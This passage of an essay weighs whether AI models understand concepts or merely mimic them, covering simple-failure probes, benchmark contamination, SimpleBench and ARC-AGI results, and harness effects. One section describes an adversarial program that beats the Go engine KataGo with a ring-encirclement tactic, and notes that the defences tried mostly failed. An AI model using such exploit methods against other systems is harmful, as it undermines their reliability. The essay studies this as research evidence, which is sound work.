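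Lawsen also asked the models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote correct ones without having to list every move themselves. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models had almost certainly seen many such programs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues a month later, repeated parts of the experiment. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the need for one very long answer, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. On river crossing puzzles that had solutions, however, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than they sound, because so many pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and the solver can then repeat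 one simple pattern until everyone is across.

Neither the output limit nor the gradual build-up of slips can explain one of the original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. The researchers suggested that river crossings with more than two pairs are rare in the training data. This would fit a model that had learned particular puzzles better than it had learned to plan, though planning a crossing may also be harder than following the regular pattern of the discs. The models in this dispute date from early 2025 or before, so the results are mainly useful as a lesson in how to interpret a collapse in scores.

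### Is the human way the only way?

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two mistakes. One is to overlook auxiliary demands that lower a model's performance. The other, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a model's competence because the model works differently from people. They think researchers should instead ask how general the model's method is.

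A good test case is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do this on a clock with 113 hours. Gilestro cites their work as evidence against the view that such systems only memorise. The network did memorise at first, but with further training it found a method that worked for sums it had never seen. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with rules such as

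cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*

This method is correct for every pair of hours, even though no child learns clock arithmetic this way. It would be odd to call it worse than counting round the dial just because people count. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-part method of addition raises the same issue, except that its estimate of the sum's size can be wrong.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) similarly argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself is reasoning, even if it learned to do so by imitating people. In their view, we should ask whether its reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like". They concede that the model is brittle because it lacks common sense and experience of the world.

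This objection is weaker against simple-failure probes than against other tests, because a probe doesn't require a human method. The answer to the question about dividing 13 marbles into unequal groups is "yes" however the system works it out. But the objection does weaken Sher's inference that a system lacks understanding if it makes a mistake no competent person would make. If there are other ways to understand a subject, they may come with their own mistakes, and a system that calculates with angles may fail where no child would. Such a mistake still shows that something is missing, but not that the system's correct answers come from mimicry.

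### When no evidence could count against mimicry

Gilestro makes a more general criticism, which he describes as a *mimicry trap*. Someone starts out convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, sees it do something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, and calls the behaviour imitation to preserve that belief. Each step can be reasonable, but the reasoning becomes a problem when no possible behaviour would change the person's mind.

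Gilestro puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose a sceptic says that real understanding requires some essence E, but that systems with and without E would behave identically and look identical inside. Every observation is then equally likely whether or not a system has E, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no evidence can count for or against E. He contrasts E with electrons, which nobody sees directly but which change what we should expect to observe.

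To escape the trap, a sceptic has to name a result that would count as more than mimicry. Gilestro asks that this result be measurable, that it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and that the sceptic commit to it before seeing the results. He thinks some scepticism meets this standard. Doubts about whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, or whether words can have meaning for a system without a body, may be responsive to evidence.

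Sher's method does better than most in this respect because it specifies which mistakes to look for. But no result could count in a model's favor if testers decided that a wrong answer shows it doesn't understand and a right answer shows only that it has learned the question. Testers can avoid this by agreeing in advance that success on new, unpublished probes will count as evidence of understanding, even if only slightly. Defenders of the models make the opposite mistake when they attribute every failure to an auxiliary demand without testing that explanation.

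Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar water by watching another bee do it. The demonstrator had always moved a ball that was farther away, but the watching bees rolled the closest one. Bees that were only copying would have chosen the far ball, so this choice is evidence that they had learned something about the goal.

At least three kinds of result would count against the mimicry view of language models in the same way.

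- *Accuracy that doesn't depend on how common the answer is.* An imitator should do better when the right answer resembles familiar text. Tom McCoy and colleagues found this in GPT-4, which decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. If a model decoded both equally well, that would count against mimicry.
- *Success where imitation leads to a wrong answer.* The invented languages of Zimmerman and colleagues are one example, and new probes with misleading cues are another.
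- *One internal model behind many answers.* Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers, its next moves changed to fit the altered board. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have no board to alter.

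The Othello result is good evidence that training on sequences can produce more than surface patterns. But it comes from a small network that learned a single task, as do the street maps of Manhattan.

### Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

The board game Go provides a good example of a simple failure in an otherwise excellent system. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. Beginners learn this rule in their first lesson. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human.

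In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from the games it won. Amateurs can easily beat the resulting program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined enough possible moves to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, their program still won 72% of the games.

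The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger many moves ahead, but KataGo gives the ring a high chance of surviving until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer during play. The attacking program also occasionally beat two other strong Go programs that it had never trained against, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

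Later defences helped less than one might expect. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three of them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained further on examples of the ring attack | 91% |
| KataGo trained against a series of new attackers | 81% |
| A Go program with a different kind of network | 78% |

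Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, which might cause it to process a group incorrectly when the group loops back on itself. The third defence tested this explanation by using a network that could relate any two points directly, but that network had the same weakness.

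The researchers found this failure by searching for it. The attacker played a huge number of games against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody has ever done this to a person, and a professional player who forgot each game as soon as it ended might also turn out to have an exploitable habit. After a search of that size, finding some weakness is little evidence that the system doesn't understand the game. This weakness is more telling because it involves the most basic rule of the game, it works almost every time, and an amateur can see and use it.

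Concluding that KataGo doesn't understand Go would leave far too much of its play unexplained. The argument for that conclusion is that a player who can't tell that a ring of stones is about to be captured hasn't grasped what capture is, and that KataGo's other successes come from something that only resembles that grasp. But KataGo judges which groups are safe in an enormous variety of new positions, usually better than professionals, and it beats opponents who are trying hard to mislead it, which no lookup table could do.

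It is more plausible that KataGo understands Go, but with a gap. Whatever it uses to judge whether stones are safe agrees with the real rule in nearly all the positions that arose in its training, but fails for stones that form a ring. The imaginary machine that knew the primes up to 100 had a similar problem, but with a much cruder rule. The working definition allows for degrees of understanding. It also makes this gap serious, because so much else in Go depends on knowing which stones are safe.

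### From one failure to a general claim

Claiming that a system understands a concept partly means claiming that it will get a whole range of cases right. One clear failure refutes the claim that it gets all of them right, but doesn't show how many others it gets wrong or what those cases have in common.

The tester can find the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model wrongly says that 13 marbles can't be divided into two or more groups of at least two. If it gives the right answer for 13 coins, the wording may be the problem. If it fails for 7, 11 and 17 of any object but succeeds for 12, it probably associates "prime" with "can't be divided up" and isn't checking whether the groups have to be equal. If it also fails for 12, it likely has trouble with dividing things into groups in general. Each result points to a different failure to generalise, and only the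 second has much to do with primes.

Woike's variants of the bat-and-ball problem work the same way. Among the online workers, 43.5% solved the original, and 36.6% solved a version with different prices and a golden bat. So most of the workers who knew the answer had probably learned a method that also worked with new numbers. The version with the trivial answer showed that a smaller group knew only the number 5.

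How often a system fails depends on how the cases arise. In ordinary games, the dangerous kind of ring is so rare that KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years. Against an opponent who aims for one, KataGo loses nearly every game. A club that uses the program to review its members' games has little reason to worry, but nobody should rely on it to beat an opponent who has read about the ring.

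## What does it mean when the simple failures disappear?

GPT-4 failed the question about Jack and Jill in the spring of 2023. If a newer model gets it right, it may be better at working out who is sitting next to whom, or it may have learned the answer from people who wrote about the question. Sher presented this as a paradox in *On Artifice and Intelligence*. Suppose language models are only powerful imitators. When researchers find a simple question that exposes one and discuss it online, their discussion becomes training data, and the next model passes by repeating what they said. Publishing each failure would then make the imitation harder to detect.

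The obvious alternative explanation is that the models have improved. One of the failures Sher found disappeared before he had published anything about it. GPT-4 correctly answered his question about the dog and the human in late March 2023, several weeks before the essay came out. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on his conversation with ChatGPT, but one odd question is unlikely to have made the difference.

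### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results on unpublished questions. GPT-4 wrongly told Sher that if you split a prime number of pebbles into two groups, one group must contain a single pebble. It also sometimes said that three different numbers can't add up to a prime, although 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Suppose the pebble question becomes famous and a new model answers it correctly. A tester could then ask about splitting 17 coins, and ask other easy questions about primes, such as the one about sums. The numbers in the table are invented.

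| | Published question | New questions about splitting | Other easy questions about primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New model that learned the answer | 98% | 42% | 40% |
| New model that learned this kind of question | 98% | 95% | 42% |
| New model with a better grasp of primes | 98% | 95% | 93% |

Reworded versions of the published question would catch a model that learned only the answer, but not one that learned how to handle splitting questions. The second case is realistic, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a reasoning test also helped a model with the other half. The old model should take the new questions too, because if it does well on them, they are easier than the published one.

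Passing a question is also weaker evidence of understanding once the question has been published. In the earlier illustration, a pass on an easy question multiplied the odds of understanding by 1.24, because 80% of systems without understanding passed too. If publication raises that share to 98%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its makers chose questions that are fairly easy for people with a high-school education and hard for models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

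| Model | Version or date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| People (nine participants) | | 83.7% |

The figures up to 2025 come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard. The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 is less certain because it comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on 8 September by the browser company Tabbit, which marks it as unverified. In November 2026, the introduction on SimpleBench's site still said that people outperformed every model and gave the top score as 81.9%, for "Claude Fable". The introduction was probably out of date, since Tabbit lists the same score for the earlier Claude Fable 5.

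Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points doesn't show that it is better than people at these questions. The nine participants answered 25 questions each, or 225 altogether. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, and the true margin is larger because so few people took part. The rise from 27.5% is much too large to be noise. Guessing would score 16.7%, and GPT-4o mini scored only 10.7%, which suggests that the wrong options misled it.

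The test relies on private questions, so memorised answers are a poor explanation for the rise. Practice with similar questions is a better explanation, since trick questions have become a popular way to tease chatbots. The standard prompt also tells models to pick "the most realistic answer", which probably helps them avoid tricks, and most users would not add that instruction. Models have clearly improved on this kind of question, but the improvement doesn't extend evenly to other kinds. In July 2026, leading models still often failed questions like the car wash one.

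### How long each ARC test stayed hard

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed hard for about five years. The winner of the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. The top competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5%. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could solve 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

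AI systems took less than a year and a half to solve most of ARC-AGI-2, which uses harder puzzles of the same type. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it in March 2025, language models without extra reasoning scored 0%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports o3's result from the following month and gives the human average as 60%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. ARC Prize had said that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, which makes the test sound easier for people than it was. A post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that the leaderboard should list people at about 53% instead of 100%.

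In March 2026, ARC Prize launched the third edition, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

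Since the official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish, these gains can't come simply from learning published answers. But a model can become familiar with ARC as a type of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that four leading developers reported ARC scores for their models in 2025. It concludes that the models' reasoning still depended on their knowledge, and that this had led to "new forms of benchmark contamination". Researchers could look for such familiarity by presenting a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC, and checking whether the model's reasoning refers to the numbers by ARC's colours.

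Specialised systems have also done well. *ARC Prize 2025* describes competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in ARC Prize's 2025 results. Faisal (2026) reports that it had risen to 91.25% a year later, in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries are built for ARC, so their success on unseen puzzles does not necessarily carry over to other tasks.

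### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

To play ARC-AGI-3, a model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much earlier information it can still use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

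| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at the lowest effort with the adapter than at the highest effort without it. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it examined the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it lost access to the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning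 and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Standard harness therefore adds an auxiliary demand, because a player has to write notes good enough to replace a memory, whereas the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. The adapter result is more informative about whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now reports both results, but it defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, as it also did in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

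TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but some of the earlier models' apparent inability to learn may have been forgetting caused by the harness, and a failure of that kind can disappear when someone fixes the test.

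### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model answers *n* independent questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes without a failure, the model could still be failing about 1% of the time. A perfect score on SimpleBench's 213 questions would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.4%. Running each question five times wouldn't lower that limit to 0.3% (3/1,065), because five attempts at one question are not five independent questions. A tester would need about 30,000 questions to lower the limit to one failure in 10,000.

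The bound holds only for questions drawn at random from the same source. Suppose users ask 1,000 kinds of easy question equally often, and a model always fails one kind. Its failure rate is 0.1%, and a random sample of 300 questions would miss the bad kind about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If the test writers never thought of that kind, no sample from their list would reveal it, however large. KataGo's weakness similarly went unnoticed in ordinary games, where its record was excellent. A simple-failure probe searches for a kind of question that nobody has sampled, so it can still be useful after a long clean record.

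### Telling repair from improvement

A developer can *repair* a published failure, deliberately or not, by training a model on material about it, and the model may be no better at anything else. Private questions help to detect repair because the model can't have been trained on material about them. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so it is safest not to reuse them.

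With little work, a program can generate thousands of variants of a question by changing its objects and numbers, but it varies only what the programmer thought to vary. A model that has practised on questions about pebbles will probably be able to answer the same questions about coins. It is more informative to change a detail that reverses the answer, as Li and colleagues did with the car wash question, or to ask about another consequence of the same concept.

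Testers can also use material that appeared after the model's training data ends. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. But recent material isn't always unfamiliar. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a random challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff, though advice about the first game may have helped.

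Paying people to find new kinds of failure is more direct than any of these methods. The organiser could offer a fixed sum for each easy question that a model repeatedly gets wrong and that nearly everyone in a separately tested group gets right. Paying more for a new kind of failure would discourage testers from submitting many versions of the car wash question. The useful measurement is how long each failure takes to find. In 2023, Sher could always find one within a few minutes. If skilled testers needed a whole day with a new model but still only minutes with an old one, fixes to published questions would be a poor explanation for the difference, because the testers could choose any subject they liked.

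Sher expected an answer to come from studying how the models work. He imagined a future GPT-17 that passes every simple test but is still an imitator, and predicted that people would eventually discover how it does so. He argued that anyone who understands how a system succeeds will also understand where it must fail. Anthropic's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small example, since its explanation of how the model adds also implies which mistakes the model should make. Sher called his prediction speculative, and nobody has such an explanation for everything a large model does.

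### Are sceptics moving the standard?

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 failed. In one, the prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, and the model gave the total as five. *My Bet*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used this list to argue that larger models would overcome such failures. A later post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. It quotes the essay's complaint that sceptics say a task requires true intelligence, then find a slightly harder one when a bigger model does it.

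Marcus can reply that the simple failures were only ever symptoms. Soon after GPT-4 came out, he called it amazing in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, but said that it had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability he had described a year earlier. ARC Prize takes a similar view of its own tests. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove general intelligence, and it intends each edition to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. New tests are also needed because models now master within months tests that were supposed to challenge them for years, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*.

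It is reasonable to replace a proxy that has stopped working, but not to count only its failures. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a system understands a concept, and you give it the easy question from the earlier illustration. A wrong answer would lower your estimate to about 5%, and a right answer should raise it to about 55%. These have to balance:

0.105 × 4.8% + 0.895 × 55.3% ≈ 50%

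where 0.105 and 0.895 are the chances of a wrong and a right answer. Anyone who would have taken a failure as evidence against understanding must therefore take a pass as some evidence for it, though perhaps not much. The exception is a question that has become public in the meantime, because the model is then no longer taking the same test. Sher's paradox is a good reason to discount GPT-4's success on Marcus's published problems, but a much weaker reason to discount progress on private ones.

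People who argue that humans outperform AI have sometimes had to lower their estimates of human performance. In September 2024, the site then called Simple Bench claimed that people could score over 90%, but its nine participants later averaged 83.7%. ARC Prize was more open about its own mistaken prediction. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it predicted that AI systems might need far more actions than people, even in games they could finish. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people, and ARC Prize published its prediction alongside that result.
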